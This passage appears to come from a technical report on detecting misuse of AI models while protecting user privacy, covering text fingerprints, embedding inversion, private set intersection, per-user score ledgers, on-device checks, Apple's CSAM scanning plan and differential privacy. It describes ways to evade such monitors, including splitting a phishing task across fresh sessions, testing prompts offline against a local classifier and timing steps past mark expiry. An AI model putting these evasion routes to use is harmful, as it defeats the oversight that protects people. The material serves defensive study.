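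SimHash, another common method, reduces a text to a single string of bits. Software gives each word or run of words an ordinary hash of, say, 64 bits. Then, for each of the 64 positions, it adds 1 for every hash that has a 1 there and subtracts 1 for every hash that has a 0. Each bit of the final string is 1 if the total for its position is positive and 0 otherwise. Changing a few words seldom changes the sign of many totals, so similar texts end up with similar strings, and the software compares them by counting the bits that differ.

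Similarity hashes need a secret key even more than exact hashes do. Each number in a MinHash signature comes from just three words, which are much easier to guess than a whole prompt. A nearly correct guess also produces a partial match, so someone who steals the signatures can improve the guess a few words at a time.

### What repetition can and can't reveal

These fingerprints are well suited to detecting repeated probing and prompts that many accounts copy from one source, such as a published jailbreak or the template behind a distillation campaign. They can match prompts across accounts without revealing who owns those accounts.

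Hashed fingerprints don't help against decomposition, where someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The fraud ring's cover letter, interview question and invoice template share almost no three-word sequences, so their fingerprints are no more alike than those of prompts from three unrelated users. A similarity threshold low enough to link them would also link them to many innocent prompts.

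Repetition isn't suspicious in itself. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports a MinHash search of about 2.5 million image-generator prompts, after exact duplicates had been removed. About 67% of the prompts still had a near-duplicate with a similarity above 0.8, mostly because individual users kept adjusting their text until they liked the picture. Questions to a chatbot are probably less formulaic, but people also reword them when the first answer disappoints them. A monitor would do better to count near-copies only of prompts that a classifier has refused or scored as suspicious.

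### Systems that match repeated attacks

The best-tested fingerprint system was designed for image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by submitting it thousands of times with tiny changes and using each answer to choose the next change. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) detects this by comparing hashes of the pictures. It rounds the colour values so that the tiniest changes disappear, then hashes every overlapping run of 20 or 50 values together with a secret salt. It keeps 50 of these hashes, chosen by numerical order, and flags a new picture that shares more than 25 of them with any earlier one. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the stored hashes and changing the salt about once a day.

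Blacklight detected every attack of all eight kinds tested, on four image collections. It usually needed two to eight pictures, though one slow-moving attack took an average of 18 to 42. When it rejected every picture it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. It compares all pictures regardless of who sent them, so changing accounts didn't help the attacker.

The false positive rate was below 0.1% on ordinary test pictures and 1.74% on still frames from videos, which resemble one another. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, so a billion would need about 2 terabytes. Li and colleagues also tested a text version on three attacks against a film review classifier. The text version caught all three at the second attempt, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

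Later work, including *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), found defences of this kind weaker against attackers who adapt to them. Catching more attacks also means flagging more innocent users, and Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematical limits for this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Language models are harder to defend this way than image classifiers, because an image attacker has to stay close to the original picture, while someone probing a chatbot can express the same request in entirely different words.

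Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, tried to make fingerprints that survive such rewording. All three work at Microsoft, where separate AI services may not share users' prompts, so an attack that one service detects can go unnoticed in another. Their system lets the services exchange fingerprints instead:

1. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details in a suspicious prompt with placeholders.
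2. It computes the prompt's embedding, in this case a list of 768 numbers.
3. It keeps only the sign of each number, as a 1 or a 0.
4. It flips some of these bits at random and sends the result to the other services, which compare it with fingerprints of their own prompts.

Gill and colleagues tested whether BinaryShield could match attack prompts with altered versions. When they changed only a few words, BinaryShield and SimHash were both almost perfect. When a language model paraphrased the whole prompt, BinaryShield's F1 score was 0.94 and SimHash's was 0.77. In a harder test, they hid the attacks among real chatbot conversations, for a total of 100,000 prompts. BinaryShield ranked the right match first 79% of the time, compared with 85% for full embeddings. The researchers estimate that ten services that together handle 100 million requests a day would each need 111 gigabytes to store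 30 days of fingerprints, compared with 7.1 terabytes for embeddings.

It is much less clear how well the fingerprints protect the prompts. BinaryShield's main setting flips about 12% of the bits, or 92 out of 768. Differential privacy, the mathematical guarantee behind this kind of noise, limits how much a record can reveal, and smaller limits protect better. The limit here is 2 for each bit, which is moderate, but in the worst case it adds up to 1,536 for the whole fingerprint, which guarantees the prompt almost no protection. More noise quickly makes the fingerprints less useful. With 27% of the bits flipped, the right match came first only 44% of the time in a collection of 50,000 prompts.

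The researchers didn't test whether anyone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint. Keeping only the signs discards a lot of information, so reconstruction is probably harder than from a full embedding, but it may still be possible. The system is also designed to find other versions of a known attack, whereas the parts of a decomposed task differ in meaning. At best, their fingerprints would show that they concern a similar subject.

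### Recovering text from embeddings

The monitor that clusters requests across accounts relies on full embeddings, each a list of a thousand or so decimal numbers. People can't read these numbers, but *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed how to turn them back into words. One trained model guesses a text from its embedding. Software computes the embedding of the guess and measures how it differs from the target, and a second trained model uses the difference to propose a better text. The process repeats with each new guess.

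Each text was 32 tokens long, or roughly 24 words (a token is a word or part of one). The first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, the guess was exactly right for 41% of the texts, and pursuing several candidates at once raised this to 92%.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table gives results from both studies.

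| Study | Text | Embedding model | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | GTR-base | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | Web passages, about 32 tokens | OpenAI's ada-002 | 61% |
| Morris and colleagues | Web passages, about 81 tokens | OpenAI's ada-002 | 8% |
| Morris and colleagues | Clinical notes, 32 tokens | GTR-base | 26% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Health-related instructions | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% |
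| Elaasar and Lopes | General instructions | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Short pieces of code | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 9.8% |

In the 2026 study, Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and pursued only one candidate at a time. A more determined attacker might recover more, so the study's lower rates don't show that newer models are safer. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may explain the high rate for health, but many people type such phrases into a chatbot.

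Embeddings can also leak private details when the full text can't be recovered exactly. The method reproduced only 26% of the clinical notes perfectly, but it recovered 89% of the patients' full names, which were invented names that researchers had inserted for the test. It also got most of the individual words right in the web passages of about 81 tokens. Recovering every sentence of a long conversation from its embedding probably isn't possible, but the embedding could still reveal who the conversation is about.

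The attack has practical limits. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the main experiment and recovered 94% of the short texts. But an attack model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered fewer than 5% of the 32-token texts. An attacker using this method therefore needs a model suited to the length of the text, as well as access to the embedding model the provider used.

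Newer attacks need less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that recovers the main content of a text without separate training for each embedding model. Another attack, Zero2Text, needs no training or leaked examples, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). The attacker only needs to be able to send text to the embedding model and see the result.

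A provider could respond by keeping its embedding model secret, like a key, but this looks unsafe in the long run. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a way to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a familiar one. For some pairs of models, the translated embeddings revealed information from as many as 80% of emails and 67% of tweets. The reconstructions were imperfect, but they included people's names, dates, financial details and lunch orders.

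### Adding noise to embeddings

The simplest defence is to add a small random amount to every number in an embedding. Morris and colleagues found a level of noise that made searches only about 2% less accurate but cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 replication. If the defence had held up, a monitor could have protected users' text with almost no loss of accuracy.

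*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) showed that the protection depended on the attacker ignoring the noise. The original attack compares a noisy target with a noisy guess, so it soon starts correcting errors that aren't in the text. The paper's attacker first estimates the amount of noise by submitting the same sentence several times and measuring how much the results vary. Ten repetitions are enough to estimate it to within about 1%. The attacker then trains software to remove the noise before reconstructing the text.

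This improved the reconstruction score by about 154% over the original attack on noisy embeddings. The original score was low, so the increase doesn't mean that the attacker recovers everything, but Wang and colleagues conclude that simple noise is not enough to prevent leaks of sensitive information. Adding much more noise isn't a solution either, because searches keep working only if the noise is minimal, according to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026).

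*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes adding most of the noise to the parts of an embedding that reveal a chosen kind of sensitive information. This could work well for names, which a monitor rarely needs. It is less promising for topics, because noise that hides a patient's questions about an infection might also hide someone else's questions about how to spread one.

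Morris and colleagues recommend treating embeddings with the same precautions as the original text, and Elaasar and Lopes call for access controls and retention rules for embeddings that suit the text. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps their embeddings for a year has in effect kept much of their content for a year.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

Keyed hashes leave one company able to test guesses. Private set intersection removes that power by splitting the secret between two parties. Each has a list, and at the end they learn which items are on both lists but nothing about the rest, apart from how long the lists are. Suppose two AI providers want to know which refused prompts both have received. One version of the method works as follows, with all calculations done modulo a large prime number:

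1. The first provider hashes each of its prompts to a number *H(x)*, raises it to a secret power *a*, and sends the results to the second.
2. The second provider raises each of these to its own secret power *b*, which gives *H(x)*^(*ab*), and returns them in the same order.
3. The second provider also sends *H(y)*^*b* for each of its own prompts, and the first provider raises these to the power *a*.
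4. The first provider looks for numbers that appear in both sets. The order of the powers makes no difference, so identical prompts give identical numbers. It then tells the second provider which ones matched.

Neither provider can test a guess alone, because computing the final number requires both secrets. A dishonest provider could still add guesses to its own list and see which ones match, so the providers would have to limit how many items they compare and how often.

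The same method allows a provider to check requests against a list that it isn't allowed to see. For example, a government laboratory might have a list of phrases that appear only in a secret weapons manual. The provider could learn that a prompt contains one of them without learning the others, and the laboratory wouldn't see prompts that don't match. Apple's 2021 plan to look for known abuse images on iPhones used a form of private set intersection. But because the list is secret, the provider can't check that it contains only weapons phrases and not, say, the names of opposition politicians.

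The basic method finds only exact matches. "Fuzzy" versions, which researchers are actively developing, also find near-matches. *xDup* (2026) describes one that humanitarian organisations could use to check whether someone has registered for aid with two of them, perhaps under slightly different spellings. The method turns each record into a string of bits and counts two records as a match if no more than a set number of bits differ. BinaryShield's fingerprints are also strings of bits, so two AI companies could in principle compare fingerprints this way without sharing them.

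Even a fuzzy comparison can find only items that resemble something already on a list. It would find a known jailbreak or a passage from a known manual, but not a new plan made up of ordinary questions. If the fraud ring used one provider for cover letters and another for invoices, the providers would find no prompts in common. They might do better to compare payment cards. Plain hashes would protect card numbers poorly, because there are few enough possible numbers to hash them all and look for matches. Private set intersection would let the providers find a shared card without showing each other their other customers' numbers.

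## Can scores computed on a server or a device replace stored text?

Scores can replace stored text for kinds of misuse that a provider can describe in advance. A classifier reads each request once, software adds a short entry to the account's record, and the provider deletes the text. Unlike a hash, an entry can describe what a request was about, so entries can link a cover letter to an invoice template even if the two share no wording. But nobody can check an entry against the deleted text, and a detailed record can reveal a lot about a user. Running the classifier on the user's device keeps more information from the provider, but a user suspected of misuse would then control the check.

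### Score ledgers in use

A score ledger is a record of such entries for each account. The running totals described earlier are the smallest kind, with one number per account. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes a larger one for a family of models on Amazon's cloud. Classifiers assign a type of harm and a level of confidence to users' prompts and the model's answers, and AWS uses the results to look for recurring behaviour. AWS doesn't store the text, and no employee reads it. If a pattern looks like a violation, AWS may ask the customer to explain it, and may suspend customers who don't respond.

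Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose zero data retention (ZDR) agreement limits the storage of text. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives longer retention periods for consumer chats that its systems flag: up to two years for the text and up to seven for the scores.

For its most capable models, however, Anthropic also requires text to be kept for 30 days, because it wants to analyse requests together. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a similar rule for two of those models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, on another Amazon service. Scores have replaced stored text for some models, but not for Anthropic's most capable ones.

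### A checklist for each user

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that one harm score per user is the wrong thing to keep. A login page, some code for sending email and a set of hosting instructions are each harmless, and each would score near zero, but together they can make a phishing kit. Software that scores each piece and then discards it has to judge the piece before anyone knows what the others will be. Their system, Magnet, keeps a checklist instead:

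1. Experts list capabilities, such as a form that captures passwords, and specify which ones each type of attack requires.
2. A language model reads the AI's side of each session and marks each capability 1 if the session produced it and 0 if not.
3. Software merges these marks into the user's checklist. Once a capability has a 1, it keeps it.
4. Software flags the user when the checklist contains a set fraction of the capabilities that any one attack requires.

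An invented example shows how the marks add up for an attack with three parts.

| Session | Password form | Deceptive email | Hosting instructions | Checklist afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, moving a website | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Wednesday, drafting an office email | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Thursday, another login page | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| A month later, setting up a server | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 3 |

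The second login page changes nothing, and a hundred sessions about cooking wouldn't either. A running total would have risen after the second login page and fallen after the cooking sessions.

Magnet ignores the user's prompts because people can easily disguise their purpose, for example by claiming to be students with a class project. A working password form in the model's output is harder to disguise. In one of Isak and Dressman's simulated attacks, the user asked for a copy of a login page as part of a "site migration", with a banner marking it as a demo. In a later session, the user asked a fresh agent to clean up leftover demo content.

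Two attacks of this kind, one on phishing and one on making an incendiary device, were tested against nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An attack counted as a success if it obtained at least half of the listed components. The success rate was 18.7% when the attacker asked for everything in one prompt, 26% when the requests came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a new session. Splitting the task made little difference for two of the models.

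Isak and Dressman then compared three detectors on 336 simulated user histories.

| What the detector used | Attacks caught | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages, read together | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet's checklist | 75.0% | About 95% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from connecting the sessions, whichever method was used. The checklist beat the selected messages, an approach that Isak and Dressman took from Azarafrooz, by only three percentage points. The small gap matters for privacy because the selected-messages detector has to keep up to 20 of the user's messages in full, while the checklist detector needs only ones and zeros. The paper is about detection rather than privacy, but a provider could delete each session's text as soon as the model had filled in the checklist.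 With 200 capabilities on the list, the checklists for a million users would take up 25 megabytes.

An attacker can also try to push the evidence out of a limited memory by repeating one suspicious session many times. With 25 copies, the share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43% for the message selection and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. Copies can't add anything to a checklist, so Magnet's decline probably reflects chance or the model struggling to read a longer history. The message selection caught 71% of attacks with 15 copies, more than with none, so small differences in this test mean little.

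The false positive rate is a bigger concern. The paper describes the test set as balanced. If that means half of the 336 histories were attacks, Magnet flagged between 3% and 4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a provider with a million honest customers would flag more than 30,000 of them. Some of the harmless histories were failed attacks rather than ordinary conversations, so Magnet might flag real customers less often.

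False alarms become more likely over time because the marks never expire. Suppose a web developer has a 2% chance of producing each of the three phishing components in any given session. After 10 sessions, the chance that the checklist is complete is (1 − 0.98^10)^3, or 0.6%. After 100 sessions, it is 65%. A provider could date each mark and delete it after, say, 90 days, but an attacker could then wait 91 days between steps.

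The tests also assume that an attacker does everything under one user ID. The provider could merge the checklists of linked accounts, as it could combine their running totals, but Magnet doesn't help identify which accounts are linked. Even a merged checklist would be of little use against the fraud ring, because honest freelancers would have the same items checked.

### Features that don't depend on the text

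A ledger could avoid describing content altogether. *Can LLM Attack Detection Work Without Storing Any Conversation Text?*, by Data Party THU, describes an experiment in which software computed 28 numbers from each conversation and deleted the words. Seventeen of the numbers, such as a prompt's similarity to known jailbreaks, came from reading the text once. The other 11 measured behaviour, such as how often the user retried and how quickly the prompts grew. The detector's F1 was 0.982 with all 28 numbers and 0.968 with only the 11 behavioural ones.

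The ratio of the two F1 scores is 98.5%. Data Party THU mistakes this for the share of attacks caught when it describes the result as detecting "roughly 98.5% of attacks".

The test data also makes the result less surprising. A small language model generated all the conversations, in five attack categories and three harmless ones. Three of the attack categories were defined by behaviour: repeated retries after refusals, prompts that fill up the model's memory, and unusual chains of tool use. Counting retries, for example, will naturally find an attack that consists of retrying. The experiment scored each session separately, so it didn't test misuse spread over several sessions.

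*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) shows how easily such a detector can end up relying on conversation length. It used how each conversation's embeddings changed from message to message to predict which of 7,525 simulated jailbreak attempts would succeed. The AUC was 0.991, but nearly all of this came from length. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 exchanges on average, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. With the conversations cut to six exchanges each, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Although the study compared successful attacks with failed ones rather than with honest use, conversation length could have inflated the text-free result in the same way.

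The experiment suggests that a ledger should store each session's highest score rather than its average. At first the software averaged the scores and caught only about 75% of jailbreaks, because harmless early messages lowered the average when an attack came late. Switching to the highest score improved detection.

DeepHub IMBA acknowledges in *Can Prompt Injection Be Detected Without Storing Conversation Logs?*, a second summary of the experiment, that the method assumes attackers behave differently from normal users, which may not always be true. The assumption might well hold for someone who sends 300 versions of a forbidden prompt, but it probably doesn't for someone who asks one careful question a day, at the same pace as other customers.

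### What the entries leave out

A ledger, like a running total, contains only the distinctions that somebody thought to record. Isak and Dressman compare their checklist to the lists of known viruses in older security software because it is precise and easy to explain but can't find an attack that no expert has broken into parts.

Entries also lose the context that a reviewer needs to judge work with both good and bad uses. Companies hire security testers to send their staff fake phishing emails, and a tester's checklist would contain the same three marks as a criminal's. Someone reading the conversations might see the client's name, a contract, and a request to count who clicked without saving any passwords. The provider could add an entry for the user's stated purpose, but Magnet leaves purposes out because people make them up. The provider could ask the customer, as AWS does, but it would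 have no conversation to compare with the answer.

The provider also can't rescore deleted conversations when it trains a better classifier. Scores from the old and new versions may not be comparable, since a request that scored 0.6 under the old classifier might score 0.4 under the new one. The provider could run both on the same traffic for a month and work out a conversion. The converted scores would be right on average, but they would still contain the old classifier's mistakes about particular people.

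Keeping text for a few days would reduce this problem but not solve it. Before the text is deleted, people could compare a random sample of entries with the conversations behind them. This would at least show how often the classifier was wrong.

### "Asked about pathogens, 14 times"

Suppose an account's ledger contains the entry "asked about pathogens, 14 times". The account might belong to a nurse, a novelist, a biology student or a patient with a worrying test result. If the entry has dates showing that the questions came in the week after a hospital appointment, anyone who knows about the appointment can guess what happened there. A police officer who sees only the entry might suspect something much worse.

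The entry could also be wrong. A classifier that applied this label to 1% of unrelated requests would produce the same entry for someone who sent 1,400 requests and never mentioned germs. Deleting the text protects that person's privacy but also removes the evidence that the label was wrong. This makes long retention of scores more troubling, particularly when a provider keeps them for years after deleting the conversation.

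Removing names from a ledger may not make it anonymous. In principle, 33 yes-or-no entries could distinguish everyone on Earth, because they allow 2^33 (about 8.6 billion) combinations. It would take more of them in practice because real entries are mostly "no", but one customer's combination of entries on a checklist with hundreds of items could still be unique.

Numbers computed without reading the text can still reveal it if they are detailed enough. *NetEcho* (2025) describes software that reconstructs conversations from encrypted network traffic. In tests on medical and legal applications, it recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. A few totals per session contain far less information than a recording of the traffic, but a ledger of every message's size and timing would be closer to such a recording.

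### Moving the check to the user's device

The classifier can instead run on the user's phone or laptop and send the provider only a verdict. This makes most sense where the provider has no other reason to see the text, as with encrypted messages. A company that runs a chatbot on its server normally needs the text of a prompt to answer it, so checking the prompt on the device protects privacy little more than scoring it on the server and then deleting it. Checking on the device would protect more if the chatbot's model also ran there, or if the server processed text in a form that its operator couldn't read.

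The main weakness of computing scores on a device is that the suspect owns the device. They can alter the software so that it always reports "harmless", or skip the app and send requests through the API from their own program. Some phones can prove to a server that they are running unmodified software, but many business customers call AI models from their own servers, which they can program however they like.

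Putting the classifier on the device also gives attackers a copy to practise on. An attacker can try 300 versions of a forbidden prompt offline and send only the one that the classifier accepts, so the provider never sees the 299 failures. The provider could ship a weaker classifier and keep its best one secret, but the device would then catch less.

A device also has no data on other people's accounts. Each of the five members of the fraud ring has a laptop that has processed only a few cover letters, not forty. If the laptops report their verdicts to the provider, the provider can add them up, but it is then keeping a score ledger again, and the suspects could have faked the entries.

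These problems matter less when the person using the machine doesn't control it. The security software maker Wazuh offers employers a program that checks prompts on employees' computers for jailbreaks, sensitive data and certain topics, and shows the employer the results on a central console. The employer can stop staff from switching it off and can combine results from the whole company. For prompt injection and jailbreaks, the program looks for known attack phrases and other simple signs. Wazuh plans a second, more thorough check in the cloud but has not built it.

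A device check can also protect users from mistakes made by their own AI agents. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, give the example of an agent that may read a company's internal prices but should email only the public ones to a customer. Their system, SealCall, lets an outside company check the email before it goes out without seeing it:

1. Trusted software on the user's side turns the task, the proposed action and relevant history into a list of numbers, and encrypts the list.
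2. The outside company compares the list with examples of unsafe actions. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.
3. The user's software decrypts the results and blocks the action if it is too similar to an unsafe example.

On 1,252 proposed actions, SealCall's average F1 was 0.840, and in one typical setup each encrypted comparison took 0.18 seconds. Luo and colleagues checked 760 verdicts against the unencrypted version, and all of them matched. This is a good way to guard against a misbehaving agent, but it can't catch a misbehaving user, because the user's side holds the key and decides what to block. The user's software could also work out the outside company's secret unsafe examples by submitting carefully chosen lists.

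The simplest use is a warning that only the user sees, such as "this message contains a password". Honest users have no reason to disable such a check. The risks rise when someone else receives the warning. In 2021 Apple announced software that would scan children's messages for sexually explicit images and could notify their parents. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* warns that such notifications could reveal a young person's sexuality to their parents and lead to abuse.

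### Apple's plan to check photos

Apple announced a second, more controversial system at the same time. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage, an iPhone would compare it with known child abuse images from a list kept by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit organisation. The system worked as follows:

1. Apple turned each listed image into a NeuralHash, a fingerprint that tends to survive resizing and small edits. It put a disguised copy of these fingerprints on every iPhone.
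2. When the owner uploaded a photo, the phone computed its NeuralHash and attached an encrypted "safety voucher". The phone couldn't tell whether the photo was on the list.
3. Apple's server could open the outer layer of the voucher only if the photo matched. Inside were a small copy of the photo, still encrypted, and one share of a key.
4. Once an account had enough matches, the server could combine the shares into the key and decrypt the copies of the matching photos. An Apple employee would then check them before the company reported anyone.

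Apple added a threshold to private set intersection in its CSAM detection system, so the server could identify matches only when there were enough of them (Decentralized Thoughts, *The private set intersection PSI protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system*, 2021). The initial threshold was 30 matches (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*, 2021). Phones would also send some fake matches, so Apple couldn't count an account's real ones before the account reached the threshold.

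The threshold uses a technique called threshold secret sharing. To require three matches, for example, a phone could hide the key 7 in the formula *y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*², with the 3 and the 2 chosen at random. Each matching photo gives the server one point on this curve, such as (1, 12), (2, 21) or (3, 34). Three points determine the curve, and the key is its height at *x* = 0, which is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34, or 7. Two points reveal nothing about the key, because a curve of this form can pass through both whatever the key is. This is exactly true in real systems, which use whole numbers modulo a large prime. For a threshold of 30, the formula has 30 terms.

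The threshold also protects against accidental matches. *Apple's CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021) reports Apple's claim of a one-in-a-trillion chance of a false positive. If one innocent photo in a million matches by accident, and matches are independent, someone with 20,000 photos has about a 2% chance of one false match but less than a one in 10^80 chance of 30 false matches.

An adversary can also create false matches deliberately. Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and published a way to run it. Other people soon produced pairs of unrelated images with the same fingerprint. In principle, someone could send a victim thirty innocent-looking pictures that match the list. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that its servers would check matches with a second, secret fingerprint before any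 employee saw them. The collisions therefore didn't prove that the system would accuse innocent people, but they showed how quickly outsiders can reverse-engineer a detector that runs on their own devices.

Caudill (2021), a security researcher, complained that Apple's technical document left important details vague. But most critics worried less about the cryptography than about what else the system could search for. The fullest statement of their case is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and other well-known computer security experts. They argued that scanning on devices would put a search tool on everyone's phone, even without suspicion of a crime. A government could then demand that the tool look for political material too, and users couldn't tell, because the list of material it searches for is secret. Determined criminals, meanwhile, could study the software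 on their own phones and learn to evade it.

Apple had tried to address the worry about governments by promising to refuse such demands and to use only fingerprints that at least two child safety organisations in different countries had supplied. These measures would have made secret additions harder, but they depended on Apple staying willing and able to resist the law in every country where it sells phones.

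*A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection* records that Apple postponed the system in early September 2021, a month after announcing it, and later abandoned it. Apple's explanation in 2023 was similar to its critics' arguments. It said that scanning for one kind of content could lead to broader surveillance, and that the scanning system would give data thieves something new to attack.

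The objection about secret lists would be stronger for AI misuse. Apple's list contained particular images, and each one either belonged there or didn't. A classifier for "dangerous chemistry" or "extremism" has no such boundary, and a small change in its training could widen the range of content it flags without adding anything to a list.

### Records that open only after enough evidence

The threshold is still a good idea, and it doesn't require scanning on devices. An AI provider could encrypt each suspicious request and store it with one share of the account's key. A single request would reveal nothing to the provider's staff, a thief or a court. Once there were enough shares to rebuild the key, a reviewer could read the requests themselves, including context that a record of scores leaves out.

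This suits misuse spread across requests because each request is weak evidence, and the threshold keeps the text hidden until enough evidence has added up. But suspicious signs in conversations are far more common than accidental matches between photos. The table uses the earlier example of a sign that appears in 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of a misuser's requests. In the table, everyone sends 5 requests a day, and the provider starts again with a new key every 30 days.

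| Suspicious requests needed in 30 days | Misusers whose records open | Ordinary customers whose records open, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | About 183,000 |
| 10 | 94% | About 950 |
| 15 | 54% | Fewer than 1 |
| 20 | 11% | Far fewer than 1 |

A threshold of 10 looks reasonable for these customers, but someone who sends 50 ordinary requests a day would exceed it within about ten days, so the threshold would have to depend on how much each customer uses the service. The table's figures also depend on requests being independent, so each conversation should count only once, as with the running totals.

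Secret sharing could also work with a checklist like Magnet's. The software would give each capability a fixed point on the curve, so a second login page would reveal the same point as the first. The records would open only after the user had obtained several different parts of an attack, no matter how often they repeated one. This would avoid keeping a readable list of what each user has done, but the experts would still have to name the parts in advance.

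The hardest question is who makes the shares, because whoever makes them knows the curve and therefore the key. In Apple's plan, the phone made them, which suited a service that never needed to see the photos. If an AI provider's server made them, its staff could read every stored request from the first day, and only company policy would enforce the threshold. If the customer's software made them, a criminal could send shares that don't combine into the key, and the provider could never decrypt the records. The provider could require a mathematical proof that each share is valid, but the customer's software would also have to send a share whenever a request looked suspicious, and a criminal would have no reason to let it.

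## What can differential privacy and aggregate counts detect?

A provider can look only at totals across all its customers instead of collecting evidence about each account. Differential privacy adds random noise to these totals so that no one person's requests can noticeably change them. The provider can learn that a large campaign is happening, but not which accounts belong to it, because the noise hides the activity of people who misuse the model as well as everyone else's.

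### Adding noise to a count

Even a total count can reveal what one account did. Suppose a provider counts the accounts that used a known scam template yesterday and shows the total to its staff. If an employee already knows whether every account but one used the template, and 40 of them did, a total of 41 tells the employee that the remaining account used it too.

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 to prevent this. To protect a whole user, the definition compares two versions of the data, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one user's entire history of requests. A system *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such versions and any set of possible outputs *E*:

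Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The number ε limits how much one person's history can change the chance of any output. At ε = 0.1 the chance can change by a factor of at most 1.1, and at ε = 1 by a factor of at most 2.7. The number δ allows for a small chance that this limit fails, and it is zero in the examples below.

The simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number *x* to the count, with probability density (ε/2)*e*^(−ε|*x*|). The noise has a scale of 1/ε, so at ε = 1 it stays within 3 of zero about 95% of the time. Suppose the staff see a total of 43. The noise was 3 if the true count is 40, which has density ½*e*^(−3), or 2 if the true count is 41, which has density ½*e*^(−2). A total of 43 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely when the true count is 41 as when it is 40, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows.

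This works because one user can change the count by at most one. If a user could add 300 to it, the noise would have to be 300 times larger. The provider therefore has to count each account only once, so someone who tries 300 versions of a forbidden prompt adds no more to the total than someone who tries one.

### Why individuals stay hidden

The definition also limits how well any such system can flag individuals. Let *D* contain a misuser's real requests, let *D′* contain innocent requests in their place, and let *E* be the outcome that the system flags this user. The inequality becomes:

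Pr[flag if misusing] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[flag if innocent] + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the system has at most a 2.7 in 100,000 chance of flagging a given misuser. If a provider has a million customers and 20 of them misuse the model, it would flag about ten innocent customers and have at most about a 1 in 1,800 chance of flagging at least one of the 20 misusers.

A better classifier or a longer detection window can't raise this limit, because the inequality applies to any computation on the data. The provider could raise ε, but a 50% chance of catching each misuser at the same false positive rate requires an ε of at least ln(50,000), or about 10.8. One person's requests could then make an output 50,000 times as likely, which would leave that person with almost no privacy guarantee.

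Differential privacy limits how much one user's requests can affect anything an observer sees, including whether an account is suspended. A provider that bans people for what they wrote therefore can't give all its users strong differential privacy against anyone who learns of the bans.

### What changes with a group of accounts

A campaign that uses several accounts is easier to detect. The inequality applies once for each account whose history changes, so with δ = 0, a campaign across *k* accounts can raise the chance of an alarm by a factor of up to *e*^(*k*ε). For ten accounts at ε = 1, that limit is *e*^10, or about 22,000.

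The table assumes a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm and a warning sign that honest customers never show. The last column gives the result for a simple alarm that goes off when the noisy count passes 10.8.

| Accounts in the campaign | Largest possible factor | Upper limit on the chance of an alarm | Chance with Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
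| 10 | 22,026 | 22% | 22% |
| 12 | 162,755 | None (the formula gives over 100%) | 85% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | None | 99% |

The factor is an upper limit, not a detection rate that a provider can expect. Most warning signs also appear in honest requests, and honest use varies from day to day. If 2% of a million customers show a sign on a typical day, the count is about 20,000 and varies by about 140 by chance alone. A campaign would need about 600 accounts to have an even chance of triggering an alarm that rarely goes off by mistake. Privacy noise with a scale of 1 would barely change that number.

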